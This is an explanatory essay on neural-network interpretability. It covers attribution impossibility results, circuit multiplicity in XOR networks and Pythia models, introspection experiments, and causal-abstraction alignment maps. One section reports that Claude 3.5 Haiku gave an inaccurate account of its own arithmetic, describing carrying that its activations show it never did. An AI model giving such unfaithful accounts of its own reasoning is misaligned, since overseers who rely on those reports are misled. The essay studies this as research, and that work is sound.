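Even for a single fixed model, attributions may not answer simple questions about behaviour. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for any method that is both complete and linear. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

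The theorem concerns how the output changes when one feature moves a little from its current value. It makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary continuously around that value, and the baseline includes values outside the range in question.
- The model could be any function that behaves in a given way within the range and consists of a few linear pieces outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size are flexible enough for this.

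Suppose someone wants to use the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours, such as rising and falling. Specificity is the guaranteed probability of accepting the first behaviour when it is the true one, and sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of rejecting it when the second is true. Under the assumptions, every rule for making the decision satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

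Tossing a coin gives ½ for both, so no way of reading the attribution comes with a better guarantee than guessing.

A model with one feature shows why. Let the baseline be 0 and the current value 1, and compare two models:

- model A: output = x
- model B: output = the smaller of 3x and 2 − x

Models A and B both output 0 at the baseline and 1 at the current value of x, so a complete attribution method must give x an attribution of 1 in both. If x increases to 1.1, model A's output rises to 1.1 and model B's falls to 0.9. If the output were an applicant's chance of getting a loan, the two models would call for opposite advice about x despite the identical attributions. The attribution reflects the total change since the baseline, but the applicant wants to know how changing x further would affect their chance.

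A study of clinical trials, cited by Bilodeau and colleagues, treated Shapley values near zero as a sign that an eligibility rule had no effect on the results. The XOR calculation shows how that inference can fail.

The theorem is about the worst case, so attributions could still be useful for models people actually train. Bilodeau and co-authors tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten networks for each. They used each attribution method to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

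Some cases escape the theorem. If the model is linear, these methods recover its behaviour exactly. If the question is only about an extremely small change, the gradient answers it. One can also vary the feature and look at the output. Suppose that someone tries n random values within a range of width δ, the output never changes faster than L times the feature, and only effects of at least ε matter. The probability of detecting such an effect is then at least

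1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

When 2ε/(Lδ) is 0.1, for example, 22 queries give a 90% chance of detecting a real effect, and the test never gives a false positive. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. Bilodeau et al. estimate that an example with ten pixels would need about 20,000. Behavioural questions like these can be answered from the outputs, but a single number per feature often discards the information needed to answer them.

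### How Claude adds, and its account of how

When a language model explains its answer, the explanation is another output of the same network. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) compares Claude 3.5 Haiku's explanation of how it added 36 and 59 with the model's internal activity during the task.

Using a simplified substitute for parts of the network, they traced which internal features led to the answer. An internal feature is a pattern in the activations that responds to one kind of content, such as a number ending in 6. They found two paths that run in parallel:

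- One path works with rough sizes. It combines "something near 36" with "something near 60" and arrives at a sum near 92.
- The other path works with last digits. It has in effect memorised that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5.

The network then combines the two results, and 95 is the closest number to 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit feature was also active when Claude completed an academic citation, where it had to work out that volume 36 of a journal founded around 1960 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

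The researchers then asked Claude how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. This is partly close to the truth, since the network does handle 6 and 9 in a separate step, but the researchers found no carrying. The same internal features had produced the answer in this conversation as when Claude was given only the sum.

The mismatch comes from Claude's training. A language model learns mainly by predicting text that people wrote, and people usually describe carrying when they explain how they added two numbers. Training therefore rewards that description whatever the network does internally. It also rewards correct sums, which the two parallel paths produce. The loss doesn't compare the explanation with the activations, so the network can learn to describe a method of addition that it doesn't use.

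A model that did carry digits would probably have given the same explanation, so the explanation is poor evidence about the method. People's explanations of themselves can also be unreliable. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes experiments, reported by Nisbett and Wilson in 1977, in which people confidently gave reasons for their choices that were demonstrably not the causes. Some of the human explanations that models learn from will have the same fault.

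### Testing whether models can report on themselves

One wrong explanation doesn't show that models can never report on their own workings, and researchers have since tried to test this more directly. A correct report is not enough. A model may describe itself as a transformer because its training included that sentence, without having inspected anything. Jack Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) gives this example and sets four conditions for calling a report introspective:

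- It must be accurate.
- It must depend causally on the state it describes, so that changing the state would change the report.
- The influence must be internal, which excludes a model that works out its state by reading what it has already written.
- The model must register the state internally before putting it into words.

*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) sets a lower standard for introspection, requiring only a suitable causal connection between the model's state and its report of that state. The connection may include a chain of explicit reasoning.

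In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can report preferences they learned from examples. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for instance, chose between flats that differed in five ways, such as floor area and ceiling height. For each character, they drew five random weights between −100 and 100 and used them to determine the character's choices. They then trained OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 5,000 of these choices without showing the models the weights.

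To find out what the models had learned, the researchers gave them new choices and estimated the weights for each attribute that best fitted their decisions. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to say how heavily they weighted each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the reported and estimated weights, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
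|---|---|---|
| Before learning the preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training to report weights | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The further training used only half of the characters, and the researchers tested the models on the other half. The random weights ruled out guesses from common sense, and the separate conversations prevented the models from looking back at their choices. Plunkett and colleagues describe the weights as part of an internal process, but they estimated them only from the models' choices. A model that made the same choices by any other mechanism would have had the same estimated weights. So the experiment shows that models can report facts about their function that nobody told them, but it doesn't show that they can report how they compute it. Plunkett and colleagues are agnostic about whether the models introspected.

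Other experiments compare a model's knowledge of itself with another model's knowledge of it. If a model has privileged access to its own workings, it should do better than an outsider with the same information. Plunkett and colleagues recount a 2024 study in which Binder and others found that, after training on the task, models predicted their own answers better than other models could. But a model might do this by working out its answer and then reporting something about it, without any insight into why it gives that answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a contrary result from Song and others, who asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgements matched the probabilities it gave those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

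In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) checked explanations against the internals of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model whose activations they could read. They trained several models, including a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, to describe what an internal feature responds to, to predict the effect of replacing some activations with those from another input, and to predict the effect of removing part of the input.

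To get the descriptions, they inserted a pattern of activations directly into the explaining model. The table gives two scores out of 100. For the first, another language model judged how closely a description of a new feature matched a reference description. The second measures how well a description of a full set of activations predicted which words would produce similar activations.

| Explaining model | New features | Full activations |
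|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, the model itself | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, a close relative | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, after aligning its activations | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, without prior alignment | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, an unrelated model | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, without training to explain | 40.1 | 43.3 |
| Copying the description of the most similar known feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

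Training helped a lot on new features, and the model explained itself better than much larger or unrelated models explained it. Li and colleagues found signs of the same advantage in the other two tasks. They interpret this as privileged access, but Llama-3-8B, a different model, did just as well, and aligning the larger model's activations closed much of the gap. The advantage seems to come from the two models encoding information in similar ways, which is a weaker advantage than self-knowledge. The reference descriptions also came from an automated method, so a high score partly reflects agreement with that method. On new features, however, the trained model's descriptions predicted activity slightly better than the reference descriptions did.

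The most direct way to test whether a model's report causally depends on its internal state is to change that state and see whether the report changes. In Lindsey's experiments, researchers add a pattern representing a concept to the model's activations and ask whether it notices anything. According to *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (2026), large models do detect such changes. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) alters hidden activations while keeping the visible text the same, so the model cannot infer the change from the text, and finds that its reports depend on the alteration. But an artificial disturbance may be easier to detect than an ordinary calculation, so a model that detects one may still be unable to describe how it adds 36 and 59.

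Researchers need access to the activations to run these tests. Someone with only the outputs can check whether an explanation fits the model's behaviour, and Claude's account of carrying the 1 would fit every sum Claude gets right.

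## Is a circuit that reproduces the behaviour the explanation of it?

Anyone with a network's weights can also study its parts separately. A circuit is a part of a network proposed as sufficient for a given behaviour. Researchers usually look for one by removing pieces and checking whether the behaviour persists, then try to work out what the remaining pieces compute.

### How researchers find and score a circuit

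ACDC, a widely used automated method, treats a language model as a graph. The nodes are the model's components, such as attention heads, and an edge joins two components if one takes the other's output as input. Suppose the task is to continue a repeated sequence, so that after "A B C D … A B C" the model should predict D. ACDC also needs a corrupted prompt, in which random words replace the second "A B C" so that the prompt no longer indicates D. It runs the model on both prompts, then goes through the edges, replacing each edge's value from the original prompt with its value from the corrupted one. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC removes the edge. The remaining edges form the circuit.

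Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, scored circuits in four standard ways:

- Faithfulness: how close the circuit's output probabilities are to the full model's.
- Sufficiency: how often the circuit's top answer is right.
- Necessity: how often the rest of the model is still right without the circuit (ideally never).
- Minimality: what share of the edges the circuit keeps.

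The first three criteria measure outputs, and minimality only counts edges. So "faithfulness" here is weaker than the property Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe, which requires the intermediate steps to match as well. Scoring a circuit is another input-output test, applied to a cut-down network. It shows which parts can produce the behaviour without the others, which no test of the intact network could show. However, more than one circuit may pass.

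To see how, we can put the counting and difference networks for XOR side by side and add their outputs:

- a = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
- b = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- c = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
- d = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- output = a − 2b + c + d

The network outputs 2 when its inputs differ and 0 when they match, and we can read any output above ½ as a 1. Of the 16 ways to keep or delete the four hidden units, six leave a network that still computes XOR.

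| Units kept | Output for 00, 01, 10, 11 | Do the deleted units compute XOR without them? |
|---|---|---|
| a, b | 0, 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
| c, d | 0, 1, 1, 0 | Yes |
| a, b, c | 0, 1, 2, 0 | No |
| a, b, d | 0, 2, 1, 0 | No |
| b, c, d | 0, 1, 1, −2 | No |
| a, b, c, d | 0, 2, 2, 0 | No |

The intact network both counts and takes differences, but someone who found only the circuit with a and b would say only that it counts, and someone who found only the circuit with c and d would say only that it takes differences.

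The result also depends on what "removing" a unit means. In the table, removed units output zero. If we instead give them their values from another input, as ACDC does with edges, only the complete network is always right. For example, if we keep a and b and the input is 00, but c takes its value from input 10, the output is 1 instead of 0.

### Eighty-five circuits for XOR

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched trained networks for circuits that reproduce the full network's behaviour. One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR perfectly. For each possible circuit in it, they deleted the rest of the network and ran the circuit on its own. They found 85 circuits that agreed with the full network on every input.

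They then looked for ways to read each circuit as a set of logic gates. For each unit, they chose a threshold, treated activations above it as 1 and the rest as 0, and looked for a gate that would produce those values from the units below. A reading is consistent if this works for every unit up to the output. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or 45,543 in total. (Searching in the opposite direction, from a candidate algorithm to a place for it in the network, also gave more than one answer.)

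The threshold makes a large difference. Méloux and colleagues list all the readings of one circuit in another XOR network. One of the circuit's first-layer units is most active when both inputs are 0, less active when one of them is 1, and least active when both are 1.

| Input | Activation | Threshold at −0.003 | Threshold at 0.321 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Above 0.321 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 or 1, 0 | Between the thresholds | 1 | 0 |
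| 1, 1 | Below −0.003 | 0 | 0 |
| Gate | | NAND ("not both") | NOR ("neither") |

The circuit's other first-layer unit follows the same pattern, so it too can be NAND or NOR. The two units can't both be NAND, because every later gate would then receive the same values for 00 and 01, which need different outputs under XOR. They can't both be NOR either, because the same would happen for 01 and 11. One must be NAND and the other NOR, but the consistency test doesn't determine which is which.

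Some of the readings differ much less than this. The list for this circuit has 24 readings but only six different sets of thresholds. Readings with the same thresholds give every unit the same value on every input, and differ only in what a gate would do with a combination of values that never occurs. For example, two readings differ only in the output gate, which is "not A" in one and "B and not A" in the other, where A and B are the two units below it. These gates give different outputs only when A and B are both 0, which no input causes. If other circuits are similar, the average of 535.8 overstates the number of substantially different accounts, though this circuit still has six rather than one.

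### Wider networks, more tasks and handwritten digits

Méloux and colleagues found that the median number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000 as the width of the hidden layers increased from two units to five. No network had exactly one reading. The medians exclude networks in which they found no reading. They also count only circuits that omit more than 30% of the network, so a full count would be higher.

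Training on several tasks had the opposite effect. The researchers trained networks with three units per hidden layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once, with a separate output for each. They expected the number of readings per gate to fall as the number of gates rose, because a network with more to do should have less spare capacity for each task. The number fell up to four gates and then showed no significant change. This gives some reason to hope that a language model, which does many things with the same weights, has fewer alternative readings for each of them, although the experiment tested no more than six logic gates.

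A larger test used a network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from handwritten 1s. The network had 784 inputs and two hidden layers of 128 units, followed by three layers of three units and the output. A search restricted to the part from the first three-unit layer onwards found 3,209 circuits that reproduced that part's outputs on the training images. Joining any of these to the complete earlier layers gives a circuit for the whole network, so the whole network has at least 3,209 circuits too. But these all share the earlier layers, which contain nearly all the weights. The test therefore shows that more than one circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour on real images, but not that this network has thousands of different ways to recognise a digit.

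The other main limit is that Méloux and colleagues ran each circuit in isolation. A circuit that computes XOR by itself may not do so inside the intact network. Suppose one unit always keeps a second unit switched off. Deleting the first unit switches the second on, and if that completes a path that computes XOR, the search records a perfect circuit that never contributed to the original network's answers.

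### Choosing between circuits

Choosing the sparsest circuit does not always single out one explanation. In the combined XOR network, the two smallest circuits are the same size and imply opposite accounts of how the network works. Méloux and colleagues report the same problem in their experiments, and they question whether a completely different explanation should be rejected because it has one more node. Sun and Toneva (2026) point out in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that finding the smallest circuit is also computationally intractable for large networks.

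A stricter response requires evidence that the excluded parts are irrelevant. This would deal with fragments that work only in isolation, and it would rightly exclude idle units. How strict it is depends on the test. If the excluded units only have to fail at XOR when run without the circuit, four of the six circuits in the table pass. If changing the excluded units must never change the answer, only the complete network passes. This second test selects a single circuit, but that circuit leaves nothing out, so it doesn't simplify the network. Neither test helps to choose between different interpretations of the same circuit.

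Others may be content with several explanations if each one predicts what the network will do and allows people to control it. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. However, the counting circuit in the combined network correctly predicts every answer on the task, yet deleting a and b would not stop the network computing XOR, because c and d can also produce it. Having several explanations may do no harm if the goal is only prediction, but removing a behaviour requires knowing every part that can produce it.

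### Different circuits in language models

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can run a search several times and compare the results. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for the copying task described above, using five models from the open Pythia family, with between 70 million and 1.4 billion weights. They built prompts from words in four frequency bands, from rare to very common, and from a mixture of all four. For each model, they ran ACDC on three fresh samples of each of these five prompt types, which gave 75 circuits in total.

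The circuits differed a lot. In the largest model, two circuits from the same band shared on average 38.5% of the edges that either contained, and two from different bands shared 36.6%, so most of the variation came from drawing a new sample rather than from word frequency. Removing a circuit left the model with 0% accuracy in 69 of the 75 cases and at most 0.44% in the rest, so different circuits could pass the same necessity test.

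Bayat Makou and colleagues tested whether these differences mean that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms. They started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found for only one. Specialised edges should mainly have improved accuracy on their own band, but in the largest model the added edges improved accuracy on the other bands 97% as much as on their own. Edges shared by most of the conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. They conclude that ACDC picks from a set of interchangeable circuits, and call the apparent differences "phantom specialization".

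To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another, and the tests detected the difference.

Adding edges and measuring accuracy is still a test of outputs. The two halves of the combined XOR network are also interchangeable by that test, although one counts and the other takes differences. The large set of shared edges is better evidence of a common mechanism, and swapping activations between bands also supported this conclusion. The study didn't examine differences between word positions or within a component, so there could be some specialisation there.

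It also found a problem with a common way of scoring circuits, which keeps every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one edge in the circuit. In these models, this raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected edges. A high score may therefore depend on connections that the published circuit leaves out.

Results from other work on larger models are mixed. According to *Certified Circuits* (2026), replacing the examples used in a search with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices an analyst has to make and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative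 circuits were common when a model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. It seems that researchers have to test in each case whether two circuits amount to the same mechanism.

### When two readings count as the same

Sun and Toneva suggest treating two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Researchers can then ask whether two models work in the same way without first describing how either works.

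The Congruity test compares two models. It first changes parts of each model that lie outside its circuit, producing variants that should have the same interpretation as the original. It then compares hidden activations, treating two sets as close if a linear transformation can turn one into the other with little error. The score is 1 if a model's variants are closer to each other than to the other model only about half the time, because the activations then don't distinguish the two models. The score is 0 if the variants are always closer to each other.

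Sun and Toneva first tested the score on a task with known answers, deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They hand-coded six transformers, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting, and made 100 variants of each. Models with the same interpretation scored high. Pairs that used different sorting methods averaged 0.43, and pairs that matched sorting with counting averaged 0.01. The score therefore reflects how much two methods differ.

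Sun and Toneva then used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found one circuit for this in GPT-2 models and a different one in Pythia models. The average scores within the two families were 0.73 and 0.92, and the average between them was 0.13. If these scores are reliable, researchers could interpret a small Pythia model and apply the interpretation to a large one. But Sun and Toneva made the variants using the circuits from those earlier studies, so any doubt about which parts belong to a circuit also applies to the test.

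Equivalence also depends on how detailed the readings are. If a reading lists the complete circuit, only that exact circuit implements it. If it is a single box marked "XOR", every network that computes XOR implements it, so the counting and difference networks would be equivalent. Sun and Toneva's definition makes the comparison precise only after someone has chosen a level of detail.

### Does a short description have to exist?

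The search for circuits assumes that networks contain something reasonably simple. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) says that research on mechanisms is guided by the belief that networks have a human-understandable description, and notes that the field has no agreed formal definition of such a description.

Seiller (2026), in *Mathematical Informatics*, offers an argument for doubt. He defines an algorithm as a graph of abstract operations that a program can carry out in detail. A program has a succinct algorithm if

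size of the algorithm ≤ f(size of the program)

where f(n) becomes a vanishing fraction of n as n grows. He then argues that the proportion of programs with a succinct algorithm tends to zero as programs get longer.

Most long strings have no short description because there are far fewer short strings than long ones. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 bits but fewer than 2⁵⁰¹ strings of 500 bits or less. If each short string describes at most one long string, then fewer than one in 10¹⁵⁰ of the long strings has a description half its length or less.

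This argument doesn't settle the question for trained networks, because it counts all programs equally and training doesn't choose weights at random. Training can produce a network with a short description. In many of the networks that combine shuffles of five cards, one formula covers all the units. Seiller applies the result only to "generic parameter configurations" and leaves open whether trained networks have succinct algorithms. If they do, he expects people to be able to describe that structure from the training data.

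The count also relies on a fixed procedure that turns each description back into one exact program. Explanations usually don't specify a program that exactly. "Count the ones and correct for a count of two" explains infinitely many networks with different weights without reproducing any of them. A network's weights may therefore be impossible to compress even though its method is easy to state. Conversely, the training code, data and random seed may reproduce a network's weights exactly, but reading them doesn't show whether the network counts or takes differences.

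A short description might also be only approximately right. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation significantly simpler than the shortest program for a model's function must differ from the model's output on at least one input. Otherwise, the explanation would be a shorter program for the same function. An error on one input in a billion may not matter, but the theorem doesn't rule out more errors than that.

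Some evidence suggests that networks for harder tasks are hard to compress. *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (2019) reported that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. It argued that systems with broader abilities should be even harder to compress. The reported limit applies to the methods of the time, and failing to find a short description doesn't show that none exists.

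Researchers can at least measure how much a proposed description explains. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) measures this by the amount of computation needed to check what part of a network does on every input. Earlier researchers who studied modular addition, including Zhong and colleagues, described the feedforward part by running it on all the inputs. By this measure, they had not explained that part at all, even though they had identified the algorithm they thought it belonged to.

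## Can interventions show which algorithm a network runs?

### A language with a hundred sentences

Philosophers asked a version of this question about people before researchers asked it about neural networks. In 1981, Gareth Evans described a language with ten names, ten predicates and 100 sentences, each joining one name to one predicate. The name *a* refers to John and *b* to Harry, while *F* means "is bald" and *G* means "is happy", so *Fa* means that John is bald.

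Evans compared two theories of what a speaker of this language knows. The list theory has 100 axioms, each of which gives the meaning of a whole sentence. The structured theory has one axiom for each name and each predicate, and a way of combining names with predicates. Both theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so a speaker's use of the 100 sentences fits both equally well.

The theories make different predictions about learning and loss. Suppose someone learns ten sentences that together contain every name and predicate once. On the structured theory, they should understand the other 90 straight away, but on the list theory they would have to learn each one separately. If an injury removes one axiom, the speaker should lose a single sentence on the list theory, but all ten sentences that contain a particular word on the structured theory.

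According to Wright (1986), Evans tied a theory's axioms to the speaker's dispositions, so the right theory depends on the causal structure of the physical states underlying those dispositions. Martin Davies developed the same example, asking whether a single state in the speaker causally explains their understanding of all ten sentences with a given name. Researchers can look for such a state directly in a neural network by running it on *Fa* and replacing the activations they think hold the name with those from a run on *Gb*. If they are right, the network should now treat the sentence as *Fb*. A network with 100 unrelated entries would have no activations that hold only the name.

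### Swapping activations between two runs

An interchange intervention replaces some of a network's activations during a run on one input, the base, with those from a run on another input, the source. To test whether the network runs a particular algorithm, researchers need an alignment map, which links activations to the algorithm's variables they stand for. They run the algorithm on the base input, but give the corresponding variable the value it has on the source input, and then compare the algorithm's output with the network's. Interchange accuracy is the proportion of base–source pairs for which the outputs agree.

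Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use an example with four binary inputs. The output should be 1 if both pairs of inputs match or if neither does. Their algorithm has two intermediate variables:

- B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0
- B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0
- output = 1 if B₁ = B₂, otherwise 0

They also give a small ReLU network for the task. Slightly simplified, it computes:

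- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)
- output = 1 − |h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄|

Under the alignment map, B₁ is 1 when h₁ and h₂ are equal, and B₂ is 1 when h₃ and h₄ are equal. Here is one interchange intervention on B₁.

| Run | B₁, B₂ | h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base: 1, 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0 |
| Source: 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
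| Base, with B₁ from the source | 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 1 |

Both runs output 0 without the swap. After the swap, the algorithm predicts 1, and the network outputs 1. The network's output matches the algorithm's prediction for all 256 base–source pairs, so the interchange accuracy is 100%.

A rival algorithm compares x₁ with x₃ and x₂ with x₄. It gives the same output for every input, because the right answer is 1 whenever an even number of inputs are 1, however they are paired. If we align the rival's first variable with h₁ and h₂, it predicts that the swap in the table will leave the output at 0, since x₁ and x₃ differ in both the base and the source. Its predictions are correct for 50% of the 256 base-source pairs, no better than guessing.

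No other alignment with this layer would give the rival a perfect score. All four hidden units are 0 for both 0, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, 1, but the rival's variable must differ between these inputs because x₁ equals x₃ only in the first. Interventions can therefore rule out an algorithm that no test of the outputs could rule out.

The test is also stricter than deleting parts of a network. In the combined XOR network described earlier, units a and b still compute XOR after the other units are deleted. If the intact network used only a ("at least one input is 1") and b ("both inputs are 1"), then giving a the value it has for input 0, 0 would change the output for 1, 0 from 1 to 0. The output stays at 1 because unit c remains active.

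### Variables spread over several units

Training rarely gives each variable its own units. Suppose an algorithm has variables p and q, and two hidden units hold p + q and p − q. Half their sum equals p. To intervene on p, we convert the activations into p and q, replace p, and convert back.

An alignment map can therefore be any invertible function of a layer's activations, not just a list of units. Researchers apply the function, swap some of the transformed values, and then apply its inverse to get activations that the rest of the network can use. Geiger and colleagues describe earlier work on a network that had learned a harder version of the matching-pairs task. No sets of hidden units lined up with B₁ and B₂, but after a rotation of a layer's activations, two sets of coordinates did.

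The researchers found the rotation with distributed alignment search, which keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the map by gradient descent until the network's outputs after the swaps match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. A high score therefore means that the search found a map that works. How much we can infer about the network from this depends on which maps the search could choose from.

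### Two algorithms with perfect scores

Even without a trained map, interchange accuracy may not single out one algorithm. Méloux and colleagues tested two candidate algorithms for XOR, built from different logic gates, on the small network in which they had found 85 circuits. They tried every way of assigning the algorithms' variables to groups of hidden units and ranges of activation. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange accuracy, with 159 perfect mappings in total, not counting any contained in a larger one.

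They then replaced the two hand-picked algorithms with a list of all formulas for XOR up to a given depth. As the hidden layers widened from two units to five, the median number of perfect mappings per network rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one.

In one network, 4 of 56 formulas had perfect mappings, but some of these rivals are similar. One amounts to "not both, and at least one" and another to "not (both or neither)", which rely on the same two facts about the inputs. XOR allows only 16 base–source pairs for each variable, so a perfect score is not very hard to get. The matching-pairs network shows that the test can reject a rival, but a perfect score for one algorithm doesn't mean that every rival would fail.

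### How a map can supply the algorithm

If researchers allow any invertible map, the test may no longer reject anything. For example, suppose we give the difference network for XOR a new first layer that copies the two inputs into units u₁ and u₂. The rest of the network computes |u₁ − u₂|, and we read anything above ½ as a 1.

Our candidate algorithm has a variable V, which is 1 if both inputs are 1. It outputs 1 if at least one input is 1 and V is 0. No unit in the network represents V, but u₁ and u₂ distinguish all four inputs, so an alignment map can calculate V from them. The map converts the activations into two coordinates, V and a label for the input the network received.

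Swapping V can produce a combination such as "the input was (0, 1) and V is 1". No input leads to this combination, so we can choose which activations the map converts it back into. We choose activations that make the rest of the network produce the algorithm's output for that combination.

| Base input | V before the swap | V after the swap | Algorithm's prediction | Activations we choose for u₁, u₂ | Network's output |
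|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3, 3 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4, 4 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 5, 5 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3, 4 | 1 |

If the source has the same V as the base, the swap changes nothing. The network and the algorithm therefore agree on all 16 pairs, so the interchange accuracy is 100%. But the map computes whether both inputs are 1, while the network only takes differences. We could build a similar map for any other algorithm that computes XOR.

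Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version of this result. For any network that solves a task and any algorithm for the same task, some alignment map gives perfect interchange accuracy, provided five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- No layer merges two inputs.
- For every possible output, each layer has some activations that would lead to it.
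- The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right output for every input.

The proof proceeds one layer at a time. Because no layer merges inputs, a map can always compute the value a variable should have. The map also keeps information about earlier variables in coordinates that the swaps do not change, so later layers can still respond correctly to earlier swaps. The third assumption guarantees that suitable activations exist for the map to return.

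The assumption that intermediate steps don't merge inputs matters most here. It fails for the matching-pairs network, which is why we could rule out the rival algorithm there. Sutter and colleagues prove that transformers with random initial weights almost surely satisfy it if their activations are exact rather than rounded. Many trained networks could satisfy it too, since an intermediate step may merge inputs but rarely has to.

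Geiger and colleagues connect the theorem to an older argument in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, on a loose enough definition of running a program, almost any physical object runs any program, because one can always pair the object's states with the program's. A common reply was that an object runs a program only if its parts also affect one another as the program's parts do. The theorem shows that even this requirement excludes very little if the pairing can be arbitrarily complicated.

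### Aligning an algorithm with random weights

A map that exists in theory may be impossible to find in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained and compared three kinds of map. The simplest kind uses individual units. Linear maps first rotate or reflect a layer's activations, and non-linear maps pass the activations through a separate invertible network.

On a version of the matching-pairs task in which each object is a list of four numbers, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones. A researcher who used only linear maps might conclude that the network holds the two comparisons in its early layers. But non-linear maps were close to perfect at every layer. The most complex maps also reached more than 80% accuracy on a network whose weights were still random.

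The next experiments used language models with between 31 million and 410 million weights. The models had to complete text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is "Juana". The candidate algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the person named first. If so, the algorithm answers with the second name, and otherwise with the first.

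Only the two larger models learned to do this. Yet non-linear maps aligned the algorithm perfectly with untrained models of every size, and somewhat less well with the smaller models after training. An untrained model can't complete the sentence, so it doesn't meet the theorem's fifth assumption. But it keeps enough information about the sentence for a map to find the answer and choose activations that produce it, so a perfect score in this experiment is evidence about the map rather than the model.

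Training doesn't always find the map that the theorem guarantees. Another algorithm for matching pairs copies the first object and then computes the answer in a single step. Its accuracy stayed around 50% with all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear maps were not powerful enough for this algorithm.

### Choosing which maps to allow

An obvious response is to allow only linear maps. They can't perform most of the computations that the non-linear maps performed, and their results followed the models' abilities more closely. In the model with 410 million weights, the accuracy of linear maps rose as the model learned the task and became nearly perfect only at the end of training. Geiger and colleagues list many studies that found variables in language models with linear maps, and in 2025 they knew of no variable in a pretrained large language model that needed a non-linear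 one.

However, allowing only linear maps assumes that networks encode variables linearly, which is one of the things researchers want to find out. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that don't. Trained to repeat a sequence of symbols, these networks store each symbol's identity in the direction of an activation pattern and its position in the pattern's size. A search with linear maps could miss such a variable. Linear maps also sometimes achieved higher interchange accuracy than the model's own task accuracy, so Sutter and colleagues suspect that even a linear map can partly learn the task itself.

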